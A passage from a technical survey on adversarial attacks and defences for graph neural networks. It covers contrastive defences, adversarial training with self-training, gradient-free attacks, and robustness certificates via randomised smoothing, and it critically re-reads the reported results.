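| ARIEL | 80.9% | 79.2% | 52.8% | 79.1% | 53.2% |
| SP-AGCL | 83.9% | 82.2% | 65.0% | 82.0% | 57.1% |
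| MLP encoder | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

ARIEL was at most 2 points better than GRACE at these budgets. SP-AGCL's advantage was much larger, especially under heavy poisoning, where the encoder can learn from a view built from features, which the attacker hasn't altered. This view helps less against evasion, because the encoder still has to process the attacked edges at test time.

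Comparing SP-AGCL with an MLP, which ignores the edges, shows how useful the defence is. On Cora with a 25% attack budget, SP-AGCL was 2 points better than the MLP under poisoning and 6 points worse under evasion. On Pubmed, the MLP scored 82.4%, while SP-AGCL scored 81.9% at a 5% budget and about 73% at 25%. Anyone expecting any of these attacks on Pubmed would have done better to use the MLP.

The Citeseer results suggest that the attacks weren't as strong as they could have been. SP-AGCL's accuracy under poisoning rose from 66.0% with a 20% budget to 69.6% with a 25% budget, and the accuracy of GRACE and ARIEL also rose. An attacker can leave part of a budget unspent, so the strongest attack with a 25% budget would do at least as much damage as the strongest with 20%.

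### CLGA: attacking the contrastive loss

Metattack and Nettack need labels or predicted labels to calculate their loss. CLGA is a poisoning attack that needs neither. It looks for the graph on which contrastive training works worst:

$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}L\big(f_{\theta^*}(t_1(\tilde A,X)),\,f_{\theta^*}(t_2(\tilde A,X))\big)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ create the two views, $L$ is the InfoNCE loss, and $\theta^*$ are the encoder's parameters after contrastive training on $\tilde A$. The surrogate is GCA, a version of GRACE that is less likely to delete important edges. The attacker computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the edges in each view, adds the two gradients, and makes the changes that should raise $L$ most.

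The resulting attack, CLGA, is much like Metattack in that it mostly adds edges between nodes of different classes. Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *Homophily-Driven Sanitation View for Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, counted the changes each attack made to Cora at a 5% budget. Edges of this kind made up 232 of CLGA's 253 changes and 248 of Metattack's 253. CLGA comes close to Metattack's count without seeing any labels because nodes with very different features usually belong to different classes.

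Metattack was designed for supervised models, but it can do more harm to contrastive models than CLGA does. A likely reason is that the contrastive loss doesn't measure misclassification, so CLGA, like global attacks that use cross-entropy, can waste changes to the graph.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that both attacks work by reducing the mutual information between the graph and its representations (how much one reveals about the other). The proof is incomplete for CLGA. They show only that the attack raises the InfoNCE loss, which lowers a lower bound on the mutual information, and that bound can fall while the mutual information stays the same.

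### GCHS: learning which edges to delete

The same paper criticises ARIEL for how it handles poisoning. If the attacker has already added edges between unlike nodes, a defence that creates an attacked view adds more of them, and the encoder learns from a graph worse than the one it received. GCHS uses a cleaned view instead.

GCHS gives every edge a probability of deletion and learns these probabilities together with the encoder. In each step it draws a set of deletions to make the cleaned view, $G_S$, and compares this with an ordinary random view, $G_R$:

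$$\min_{P,\theta}\;L\big(f_\theta(G_S),f_\theta(G_R)\big)+\eta\,\operatorname{tr}\big(X^\top L_SX\big),\qquad \sum_eP_e\le\epsilon$$

The vector $P$ holds the deletion probabilities, $L_S$ is the normalised Laplacian of the cleaned graph, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the second term, which penalises edges between nodes with different features, as a similar term does in Pro-GNN. Deleting every edge would reduce this term to zero, so the limit $\epsilon$ on the expected number of deletions is essential. Each random draw either deletes an edge or keeps it, so it has no useful gradient, and GCHS computes gradients from a smooth approximation instead.

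Most defences choose settings such as $\eta$ by checking accuracy on labelled nodes. GCHS instead groups the nodes by their representations and picks the training step with the fewest edges between groups, relative to the groups' sizes. This measure had a correlation of −0.89 with accuracy for values of $\eta$ between 0.1 and 3.

Zhu and colleagues tested GCHS against poisoning by Metattack and CLGA on six datasets. They report that it beat seven other methods in nearly all cases, often by a large margin, at classifying nodes and at grouping them without labels. Neither attack takes the cleaning step into account. GCHS relies on the same signal as Jaccard-GCN, so an attacker who knew about it could probably evade both in the same way.

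### An adaptive test of contrastive models

Guerranti and colleagues noted that earlier papers had either not tested robustness or had tested it with random noise and attacks designed for other models. They instead trained the encoder with its contrastive loss, fixed its parameters and trained a linear classifier on top, then attacked the encoder and classifier together with full knowledge of both. The attacker could change 5% of the edges after training. They used PR-BCD and its greedy version, plus PGD for whole graphs, and reported the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, averaged over 15 runs.

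For graph classification, they compared two supervised models, a GCN and a GIN, with three contrastive ones. InfoGraph matches each graph's summary to the representations of its parts. GraphCL compares two random views of each graph. AD-GCL trains a second network to delete edges so that the view differs as much as possible from the original. The PROTEINS and DD datasets contain protein structures, and NCI1 contains molecules. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack, and the fall as a percentage of clean accuracy.

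| Model | PROTEINS | NCI1 | DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, supervised | 74.0 → 68.0 (8%) | 74.7 → 33.9 (55%) | 70.0 → 8.6 (88%) |
| GIN, supervised | 66.0 → 46.1 (30%) | 76.0 → 38.7 (49%) | 63.4 → 16.2 (75%) |
| InfoGraph | 63.9 → 31.5 (51%) | 66.9 → 14.7 (78%) | 64.8 → 20.1 (69%) |
| GraphCL | 65.9 → 40.3 (39%) | 73.1 → 32.2 (56%) | 68.9 → 15.7 (75%) |
| AD-GCL | 73.7 → 26.3 (64%) | 71.8 → 14.4 (80%) | 76.7 → 29.2 (62%) |

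All three datasets have two classes, so random guessing would be right about half the time. After the attack, every model except the GCN on PROTEINS did worse than that.

For its headline result, the paper subtracts the GCN's relative fall from each contrastive model's on each dataset, then averages the differences across the three datasets. All three contrastive models have a larger relative fall than the GCN on average, and the paper concludes that contrastive methods seem to lower robustness. (The text describes a positive difference as better than the GCN, but under the formula it is worse.) The averages depend almost entirely on PROTEINS, where the GCN's fall was unusually small.

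| Model | Extra fall compared with the GCN, all three datasets | Without PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGraph | 15.9 points | 2.4 points |
| GraphCL | 6.7 points | −5.4 points |
| AD-GCL | 18.6 points | −0.2 points |

Without the PROTEINS dataset, one contrastive model is slightly worse than the GCN, one is about equal and one is better. The data therefore support the paper's more cautious statement that contrastive training does not consistently improve robustness, but not the claim that it generally lowers robustness.

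The GCN may also be the wrong comparison. GraphCL and the supervised GIN had the same number of layers, layer width, learning rate and training rounds on each dataset, so the main difference is probably the training method. Under attack, GraphCL's accuracy fell by 9 points more than GIN's on PROTEINS, 7 more on NCI1 and 1 more on DD. This suggests that contrastive training has a small disadvantage that doesn't depend on one unusual result, although GraphCL's accuracy under attack varied by up to 10 points between runs.

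PGD did less damage to GIN than random edge flips on all three datasets. On NCI1, GIN's accuracy was 71.6% after PGD and 54.5% after random flips. PR-BCD or its greedy version was stronger in every case, so PGD's weakness doesn't affect the table.

### DGI's better results on node classification

The results for single nodes were mixed. The next table gives accuracy before and after the attack on three citation networks, again with the relative drop.

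| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, supervised | 77.6 → 59.4 (24%) | 64.0 → 47.7 (25%) | 75.3 → 57.0 (24%) |
| GraphCL | 72.0 → 54.7 (24%) | 59.6 → 46.5 (22%) | 74.3 → 54.0 (27%) |
| GCA | 79.1 → 61.6 (22%) | 60.1 → 43.6 (28%) | 78.6 → 56.8 (28%) |
| DGI | 83.2 → 75.7 (9%) | 72.9 → 67.5 (7%) | 81.5 → 77.2 (5%) |

GraphCL and GCA were about as fragile as the GCN, but DGI was much less fragile. Guerranti and colleagues suggest this is because DGI learns to recognise a corrupted graph as different, whereas the other two learn to treat altered views as the same. They leave a closer study to future work.

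DGI's encoder had one layer on these graphs and the GCN had two, so an attacker could influence DGI only through edges at the target or changes to its neighbours' degrees. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because GraphCL also had one layer, with the same width as DGI on Cora and Citeseer, and still lost 22% to 24%. The attack's gradients on DGI may also have been poor. A tester could check this by running DGI on graphs altered to fool GraphCL and the GCN.

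DGI's advantage may not last at larger budgets either. In and colleagues tested a version of DGI with adversarial training on Cora. Under evasion attacks, its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.4% at a 5% budget and to 49.2% at 25%, slightly below GRACE's.

The paper reports conflicting results on ogbn-arxiv. Its main table shows the GCN losing 83% of its accuracy and GraphCL 73%, so GraphCL looks more robust. The detailed table for the same experiment shows the opposite, with losses of 27% for the GCN and 42% for GraphCL. DGI lost 11% in both tables and was the most robust model in each. GCA ran out of memory.

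Guerranti and colleagues used each model's original settings, so tuning might have made the contrastive models more robust. They also tested only one model with adversarially chosen views, AD-GCL, and its views only delete edges. The results therefore don't show how GROC, ARIEL, SP-AGCL or GCHS would do in the same test. GROC would be the easiest to check because at test time it is an ordinary two-layer GCN with a linear classifier, which PR-BCD can attack directly.

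## Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the training graph and teaches the model to classify the labelled nodes correctly despite the attack, whereas contrastive defences learn from attacked graphs without labels. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have remained effective for image classifiers. The early evidence that it works on graphs was weak, because it came from tests that a model can pass by memorising the graph.

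### The min-max objective

The model's parameters $\theta$ should give the lowest loss on the worst graph that the attacker may produce:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\;\sum_{i\in V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X)_i,\,y_i\big)$$

Here $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $\ell$ is the loss on one node. The inner maximum is an evasion attack on the current model. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a GNN, so training alternates between the attacker and the model. In their paper on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues use this loop:

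```
train f for 10 epochs on the clean training graph

repeat for up to 3,000 epochs:
    attack the training graph, using the current f
    take one training step for f on the attacked graph
    attack the validation graph, using the updated f
    save f if its loss on the attacked validation graph
        is the lowest so far
    stop after 200 epochs without improvement

return the saved f
```

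The attack starts afresh in every epoch because changes that worked against an earlier version of the model may not work against the current one. Each attack takes 20 gradient steps, and one epoch includes 40 attack steps for a single training step. The final test uses a much stronger attack, with at least 400 steps. The attack and the training both use the tanh margin loss.

### Self-training and the memorising model

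Xu and colleagues, who adapted PGD to graphs in 2019, also used it for adversarial training and reported gains in robustness. They combined it with self-training, which gives the model more labels to learn from. An ordinary model $f_{\theta'}$ first trains on the labelled nodes and predicts the classes of all the others. A new model then trains on every node, using the true labels where they exist and these predictions, or pseudo-labels, elsewhere. With adversarial training, the objective becomes

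$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\Big\{\sum_{i\in V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X)_i,\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X)_i,\,f_{\theta'}(A,X)_i\big)\Big\}$$

The pseudo-labels in the second sum come from the clean graph $A$. In the transductive setting that graph includes the test nodes, so the new model learns what an unattacked model would predict for the nodes that the attacker later targets.

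Gosch and colleagues prove that this setting has a trivial solution. Take any GNN $f$ and add a memory that replaces whatever graph it receives with the clean training graph:

$$\tilde f(\tilde A,X)=f(A,X)\quad\text{for every }\tilde A\in\Phi(A)$$

Let $E(f)$ be the number of errors on the clean test nodes and $E_{\text{adv}}(f)$ the number under the worst allowed attack. The attacker's changes never reach $f$, so

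$$E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f)=E(\tilde f)=E(f)$$

The model with the memory is perfectly robust and loses no accuracy. A second proposition shows that no adversarial training could do better. Suppose $f^*$ has the fewest possible errors on the clean graph. An attacker may always leave the graph alone, so an attack can never reduce the number of errors below the clean number. For every model $f$, this gives

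$$E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f^*)=E(f^*)\le E(f)\le E_{\text{adv}}(f)$$

Ordinary training plus a stored copy of the graph therefore solves the whole min-max problem. This solution would be useless in practice because the model would also ignore genuine new edges.

The proof shows that a model can cheat in this setting, but not that earlier models did. To find out where their robustness came from, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. Under PGD with a 10% budget, self-training alone produced most of the gain in robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust. They found the same pattern with other models, with a 5% training budget, and on Citeseer.

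A more flexible model came close to the perfect robustness of the proof. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, which can learn to ignore a node's neighbours, on pseudo-labels and against an attacker who could change as many edges as Cora has. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.4% after PR-BCD attacked with that full budget. A greedy attack, the most damaging of the four, reduced it to 80.6%. They explain that the model had learned to behave like an MLP, matching each node's features to the pseudo-label it had seen in training. For comparison, Kipf and Welling's MLP, trained on 140 true labels, reached only 55.1% on Cora.

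Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used the transductive setting. As a remedy, they leave the validation and test nodes out of the training graph and add them only for evaluation. A stored copy of the training graph then can't be used to tell which of a new node's edges are genuine. It could still be used to reverse changes between two nodes that were already in the graph, which is one reason the genetic attack EvA changes only node pairs with at least one end in the test set.

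Self-training is still useful in the inductive setting, where it no longer reveals anything about the test nodes. On Cora ML, it raises the number of nodes with a label or pseudo-label from 140 to about 2,400.

### Learning how much weight each hop gets

Gosch and colleagues also argue that a GCN can't adapt enough to benefit from adversarial training. Its weight matrices transform the features, but a fixed formula sets how much each neighbour contributes. GPRGNN makes part of this formula learnable. An MLP first turns each node's features into class scores $H$, and the model then mixes the scores over neighbourhoods of increasing size:

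$$Z=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^kH\Big)$$

where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from the GCN and $K=10$. Training adjusts the coefficients $\gamma_k$, so the model learns how much to rely on the node itself ($\gamma_0$), its direct neighbours ($\gamma_1$) and nodes further away. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model is an MLP. A GCN layer puts all the weight on $k=1$, and APPNP uses several hops but fixes the coefficients in advance. Learned coefficients can also be negative, which helps in graphs where neighbours usually belong to different classes.

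The toy example, where four added −1 neighbours flip a target with two +1 neighbours, shows what this freedom is worth. Suppose the model instead outputs the sign of

$$0.3\,x_v+0.7\,\bar x_v$$

where $x_v$ is the target's own feature and $\bar x_v$ is the mean over the target and its neighbours. After seven additions the mean is −0.4 and the output is 0.02, so the prediction holds. The eighth addition flips it. If the target's own weight were 0.5 or more, no number of added neighbours would be enough.

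The new formula is more robust, but it makes some errors that the ordinary mean avoids. If the target's own feature is misleading, say −1 when both neighbours are at +1, the ordinary mean is still positive and the prediction is correct. The new formula gives −0.07, so the prediction is wrong. Adversarial training has to find weights that balance the two kinds of error, which it can do only if those weights are trainable.

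ChebNetII, the other model that Gosch and colleagues propose, also learns one coefficient per hop. It replaces the powers of the adjacency matrix with Chebyshev polynomials, defined by $T_0=I$, $T_1=L$ and $T_k=2LT_{k-1}-T_{k-2}$, where $L$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops. The polynomials can express the same mixtures of hops but have better numerical properties.

### Results on unseen nodes

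The next table gives accuracy under attack with a budget of 25% of the attacked nodes' edges. The attacker had full knowledge of each model. The models in the last column were trained against the same attack used in the test, but with a 20% budget.

| Dataset | Attack | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | LR-BCD | 45.3% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
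| Citeseer | PR-BCD | 38.0% | 45.9% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| Cora | LR-BCD | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Cora | PR-BCD | 44.1% | 52.0% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| Cora ML | LR-BCD | 48.5% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
| Cora ML | PR-BCD | 38.0% | 46.6% | 54.9% | 69.0% |
| Pubmed | LR-BCD | 52.8% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 74.7% |
| Pubmed | PR-BCD | 39.3% | 42.7% | 50.8% | 68.8% |

Adversarial training adds between 2 and 18 points to self-training in every row, but on Citeseer and Cora self-training contributes more than adversarial training. With a 10% budget under LR-BCD, adversarial training added 9 points on Pubmed, 4 on Cora ML, 2.5 on Citeseer and nothing on Cora. These are averages over only three splits of the data, with standard errors of up to about 5 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

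Gosch and colleagues highlight a fourfold gain in robustness on Cora ML, measured by how much accuracy the attack removes. Under the LR-BCD attack at 25%, an ordinary GCN loses 34.0 points and the adversarially trained GPRGNN loses 8.9, which is close to a fourfold gain. But only part of this gain comes from adversarial training. Switching from a GCN to an ordinary GPRGNN reduces the loss to 26.5 points, self-training reduces it to 19.1, and adversarial training then roughly halves that.

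The comparison with Soft-Median-GDC has a similar problem. Soft-Median-GDC kept 61.5% accuracy on Citeseer under LR-BCD at 25%, almost 9 points less than the adversarially trained GPRGNN. But it did not use self-training, and GPRGNN with self-training alone was 2 points ahead of it.

The results partly support the argument about flexible models. Under LR-BCD at 25%, adversarial training added only 1 to 4 points to a self-trained GCN on the four datasets. It helped the graph attention network (GAT), with its learned weights, far more. On Cora ML, GAT's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 59.2%, still well below GPRGNN's. But a learnable filter evidently isn't enough by itself for a large gain, since ChebNetII, which has nearly the same freedom as GPRGNN, gained about 4 points on Citeseer and Cora ML and lost almost 2 on Cora.

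Adversarial training also worked on graphs with less homophily. Under the LR-BCD attack at 25%, it raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 28.4% to 33.8% on Squirrel and from 49.7% to 62.8% on WikiCS, a network of computer science articles on Wikipedia. On synthetic graphs whose edges mostly join different classes, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 67.0%. Part of these gains may come from self-training.

Training against LR-BCD changed GPRGNN's clean accuracy only slightly across all seven of these datasets, from a 2.2-point drop on Squirrel to a 1.7-point gain on Pubmed. Self-training probably hides some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. On Cora ML, GPRGNN reached 84.6% with self-training alone and 83.3% with both.

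### What the training attack is allowed to change

A model learns to resist the attack used in its training, so that attack's budget affects what the model learns. Gosch and colleagues first show this on the Karate Club graph, a small social network. When the attack had no limit on the changes at each node, GPRGNN learned to ignore the edges almost entirely. With the limit, it became robust while still using the edges.

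The coefficients on the citation networks show a similar pattern. After training against PR-BCD, which has no local limit, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ were large, $\gamma_4$ was smaller, and the coefficients for odd numbers of hops were close to zero. A node's data reaches its neighbours after one step and partly returns after two, so the even hops contain much of the node's own data. Training against PR-BCD also turned the model from a low-pass filter, which smooths out differences between neighbours, into a high-pass filter, which emphasises them. The model remained a low-pass filter after training against LR-BCD.

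Gosch and colleagues report that on Cora, Cora ML and Pubmed, the model trained against PR-BCD was more robust to both attacks at a 25% budget than the model trained against LR-BCD. On Cora ML, it kept 76.7% accuracy under LR-BCD, compared with 74.4% for the model trained against that attack. On Citeseer, each model did best against the attack it trained on, but the advantage under LR-BCD was only 1.6 points.

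This doesn't make PR-BCD the better choice for training. If a model relies less on edges, part of its robustness score may come from over-robustness. An MLP trained on the same pseudo-labels would show how much of the accuracy under attack still depends on the graph, but the paper's accuracy tables don't include one. An operator should set the training budget to match what a real attacker could do at each node, even if a looser budget gives a higher robustness score.

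### Cost and results on a larger graph

Adversarial training on ogbn-arxiv would need several terabytes of memory with PGD on the full adjacency matrix, but needs less than 20 GB with LR-BCD. An epoch with LR-BCD takes about ten seconds, so even the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take a little over eight hours.

The gains on ogbn-arxiv were much smaller. Every training node in this graph has a true label, so self-training can't contribute, and the attacks used in training had a 5% budget.

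| Model | Attack used in training | Clean | LR-BCD, 1% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN | None | 71.9% | 63.9% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 70.9% | 64.4% | 53.5% | 48.4% |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 70.3% | 63.8% | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| APPNP | None | 70.6% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 46.9% |
| APPNP | LR-BCD | 68.2% | 63.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

Training against PR-BCD made GPRGNN 6 points worse under PR-BCD at a 10% budget and 2 points worse at 5%, the budget used in training. This is possibly because 20 attack steps find only weak changes among 14 billion pairs of nodes, so the model never trains on strong ones. APPNP, which has fixed coefficients, gained more than GPRGNN at the larger budget, whereas GPRGNN gained more on the small graphs.

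Gosch and colleagues report a more favourable result for GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD with a 10% budget. An attacker had to make twice as many changes to push its accuracy below an MLP's as they did when GPRGNN was trained normally.

### EvA against adversarially trained models

All these tests used gradient attacks, which can fail because the model's gradients are poor. EvA needs no gradients, so it can test whether the robustness is real. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a GCN and a GPRGNN on Cora ML against three attacks, each with a 20% budget, and then attacked the trained models in the inductive setting. The table gives the models' accuracy under a final attack with a 5% budget.

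| Model | Attack used in training | Under PR-BCD | Under EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | None | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| GCN | LR-BCD | 69.8% | 56.3% |
| GCN | EvA | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 72.9% | 63.4% |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 71.5% | 62.9% |
| GPRGNN | EvA | 70.3% | 60.9% |

EvA lowers the accuracy of every model by 9 to 14 points more than PR-BCD does, so tests with gradient attacks alone overstate how robust adversarially trained models are, but not how much the training helps. With a 10% budget, training GPRGNN against LR-BCD raised its accuracy from 57.9% to 66.9% under PR-BCD and from 42.2% to 56.6% under EvA. Poor gradients can't explain the gain, because it is larger under EvA, which doesn't use gradients. The exact size of the gain under EvA is uncertain, because the ordinary GPRGNN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.5 points across the five splits.

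Training against EvA adds little over training against LR-BCD. Under EvA, it raised the GCN's score by 1.6 points and lowered GPRGNN's by 2.6. Both differences are within the variation between splits, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe the additional robustness as not significant. A full EvA run also classifies 512,000 altered graphs, far too many to repeat in every epoch of a long training run, so a stronger attack is not necessarily better for training.

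A defence that changes how the model combines neighbours may withstand larger attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA pushed many ordinary and robust models below an MLP's accuracy with a budget of about 5%, but needed at least 20% to do the same to a model with the Soft Median defence.

### Graph transformers and injected nodes

Adversarial training needs an attack that can run on the model in every epoch. Foth and colleagues used their smooth substitutes to create one for graph transformers. They report that training on the altered graphs made the transformers substantially more robust. In their experiments, the transformers' flexibility could also make them significantly more robust than classic message-passing models, much as GPRGNN and GAT gained more from adversarial training than a GCN did.

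Their tests on fake news include node injection, which adds a difficulty to the training loop. A partial edge to a candidate node means that the node itself is only partly in the graph. Foth and colleagues estimate the probability $p_i$ that node $i$ is connected by starting with $p_i=1$ for every node and repeating

$$p_i\leftarrow 1-\prod_{j}\big(1-\tilde A_{ij}\,p_j\big)$$

over the node's neighbours $j$. A candidate with edges of weight 0.5 to two users who are already in the retweet tree gets a probability of $1-0.5\times0.5=0.75$. The model then gives that node three quarters of its normal influence when it pools the node representations, and reduces the attention that other nodes pay to it in the same way.

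Memorising the training data doesn't help with this task, because each news story has its own tree and the test trees are new to the model. But the injected nodes are all real users, so training on them prepares a detector better for hijacked or recruited accounts than for an attacker who can invent a profile.

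## Certificates of robustness

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a model's prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. It gives a lower bound on the model's robustness, whereas an attack can give only an upper bound, because a better attack may need fewer changes.

In the toy example, the target has a sum of 3, and no edge change can lower the sum by more than 1. Three changes can at worst bring it to 0, a tie, so the prediction is certified against any three changes. Four changes do flip it, so the target's robustness, the smallest number of changes that flips its prediction, is exactly 4. For a trained GNN, attacks and certificates seldom give an exact value. If the best attack found needs nine changes and the certificate covers three, the robustness could be anything from four to nine.

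Exact verifiers close this gap only for very small GNNs. The first certificates for GNNs, from 2019 and 2020, each worked for a few architectures and covered changes to either edges or features, but not both. Most later methods build a voting classifier from the GNN and certify the vote, without analysing the GNN itself.

### Voting over randomly altered graphs

In randomised smoothing, a base model $f$ classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph. The smoothed classifier $g$ outputs the class with the most votes:

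$$g_v(G)=\arg\max_y\,p_y(G),\qquad p_y(G)=\Pr\big(f_v(\phi(G))=y\big)$$

Here $\phi(G)$ is a random copy of the graph $G$, and $p_y(G)$ is the share of copies on which $f$ assigns node $v$ to class $y$. The proof uses only these shares, so $f$ can be any GNN.

Suppose there are two classes, and the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.9 and never adds one. An attacker inserts three edges. All three vanish from a copy with probability $0.9^3=0.729$, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of the clean graph. If the correct class has a share $p$ of the votes on the clean graph, it therefore keeps at least $0.729\,p$ after the attack, even if every copy that still contains an inserted edge votes for the other class. The correct class keeps its majority if

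$$0.729\,p>0.5,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{0.5}{0.729}\approx0.686$$

Smoothing with this noise can certify robustness to at most six inserted edges. If an attacker inserts seven, the noise deletes all of them with probability 0.478, which is below one half, so even a unanimous vote on the clean graph doesn't guarantee the same majority on the attacked graph.

Deletions are easier to certify than insertions. If the attacker removes three edges, those edges are already missing from 72.9% of the clean graph's copies. At worst, all the wrong votes come from those copies, and the wrong class's share rises from $1-p$ to $(1-p)/0.729$. The correct class keeps its majority if $p$ is above 0.636. The gap between deletions and insertions widens for larger budgets. With 99% of the votes, the certificate covers 37 deletions but still only 6 insertions.

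There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the certifier estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. At 99% confidence, 7,000 correct votes out of 10,000 are enough to establish that $p$ is above 0.686, but 700 out of 1,000 are not. The guarantee has a 1% chance of being wrong at this confidence level.

### Different noise for edges and missing edges

Attackers mostly add edges, so a useful certificate has to cover more than a few insertions. Noise that also adds random edges can help, because noisy copies of the clean graph then sometimes contain the attacker's edges. But nearly all pairs of nodes in a real graph have no edge, so even rare flips add many edges. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, calculate that flipping each pair in Cora ML with a probability of 1% would add about 28 random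 edges per node, when the average node has about 6. They therefore use two probabilities, $p_-$ for deleting an existing edge and $p_+$ for adding a missing one.

To certify $r_a$ insertions and $r_d$ deletions, they need to consider only the $r_a+r_d$ pairs that the attacker changes, because the noise treats every other pair the same way in both graphs. They group the random copies by $q$, the number of these pairs on which the copy differs from the clean graph. Every copy in a group has the same likelihood ratio $\Lambda_q$, which is the probability of drawing that copy from the clean graph divided by the probability of drawing it from the attacked one:

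$$\Lambda_q=\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a-q}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d-q}$$

In the worst case, the correct votes come from the groups with the highest ratios, whose probability falls by the largest factor after the attack. The certifier therefore assigns correct votes to groups in descending order of ratio until they account for the share $p$, then adds up the probability of those votes under the attacked graph. If the total is above 0.5, the prediction is certified. There are only $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, however large the graph is, whereas an earlier method needed up to about $n^4$ groups for a graph with $n$ nodes.

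Bojchevski and colleagues measured how many changes to the word features they could certify for a GCN on Cora ML. The table gives the average over all nodes.

| $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Deleted words certified | Added words certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Noise that only deletes (last row) covers the most deletions but few additions, as in the worked example. Certifying all the Cora ML nodes with a million copies of the graph took less than 25 minutes. Changes to edges were harder to certify than changes to features, and added edges were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust to changes in the graph.

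### Certified accuracy and its cost

The certified ratio is the share of nodes whose prediction provably can't change, whether it is right or wrong, while certified accuracy counts only the nodes whose prediction is also correct. Adding more noise makes it possible to certify against larger attack budgets, but it also makes the noisy copies of the graph harder to classify, so the smoothed model may be much less accurate than the base model even without an attack.

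The adversarial training experiments in the previous section included a smoothing test on Citeseer that shows this drawback. The noise deleted 60% of the edges and added 1% of the missing ones, which gave each node more than 20 random neighbours.

| Base model | Accuracy without smoothing | Smoothed accuracy | Certified, 3 insertions | Certified, 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
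| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9% | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training | 73.7% | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |

With smoothing, the ordinary GCN lost almost half its accuracy and kept hardly any certified predictions, whereas the adversarially trained GPRGNN lost about a point of accuracy. The smoothed accuracies are uncertain by around 10 points, but the differences in certified accuracy are far larger. Some of GPRGNN's advantage may come from relying less on edges. An MLP would have even higher certified accuracy relative to its own accuracy, because every correct prediction it makes is certified against any number of edge changes. A certified accuracy below the MLP's is therefore of no practical use against edge attacks.

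*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repairs each noisy copy of the graph before the GNN classifies it, to recover the lost accuracy. It removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adds edges between nodes with similar ones. The certificate needs no new proof, because the existing one holds for any base model, including the repair step and GNN combined.

They also discard votes in which the GNN has little confidence. This needs a new proof, because an attack could change which votes the filter discards. The deletion-only example shows why it can still work. Suppose the correct class has 65% of the votes and the other class has 35%, which is not enough of a lead to certify three insertions. Suppose also that the filter reduces these shares to 60% and 10% of the original total. After three insertions, the correct class keeps at least 43.7%. The other class gets at most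 34.4%, with 7.3% from the copies that lost all the inserted edges and 27.1% from the rest, so the prediction is now certified.

On Citeseer with up to 20 inserted edges, the full method raised certified accuracy from 14.7% to 72.6% and added less than 1% to the running time. However, the baseline was unusable even before any attack. Its accuracy was also 14.7%, slightly worse than guessing among six classes. Every correct prediction was certified, probably because the model gave nearly every node the same class, which no attack could change. Since the repair step relies on node features, an MLP trained on the same split would be a more informative comparison.

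### Certificates against injected nodes

Smoothing can also cover injected nodes if the noise deletes whole nodes as well as edges, as in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023). Suppose the noise deletes each node with probability 0.8 and each remaining edge with probability 0.5. An injected node whose only edge leads to the target is then disconnected from it with probability $0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.9$, and three such nodes are all disconnected with probability $0.9^3=0.729$. The threshold is again 0.686. The calculation doesn't use the injected nodes' features, so the certificate holds however extreme those features are.

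The probability falls quickly as the attacker adds nodes, to about 0.003% with 100 nodes. A certificate for a single prediction must cover the case where the attacker aims every injected node at that one target, so it fails at any realistic budget.

A collective certificate bounds how many predictions one attack can change at once. Suppose ten nodes each need four edge changes to flip their predictions, and an attacker can make twelve changes, each of which affects only one of the nodes. If we certify the nodes one at a time, none of them is safe, because the attacker can flip any one of them. But the attacker can flip at most three in total, so at least seven predictions will survive, although we can't know in advance which ones.

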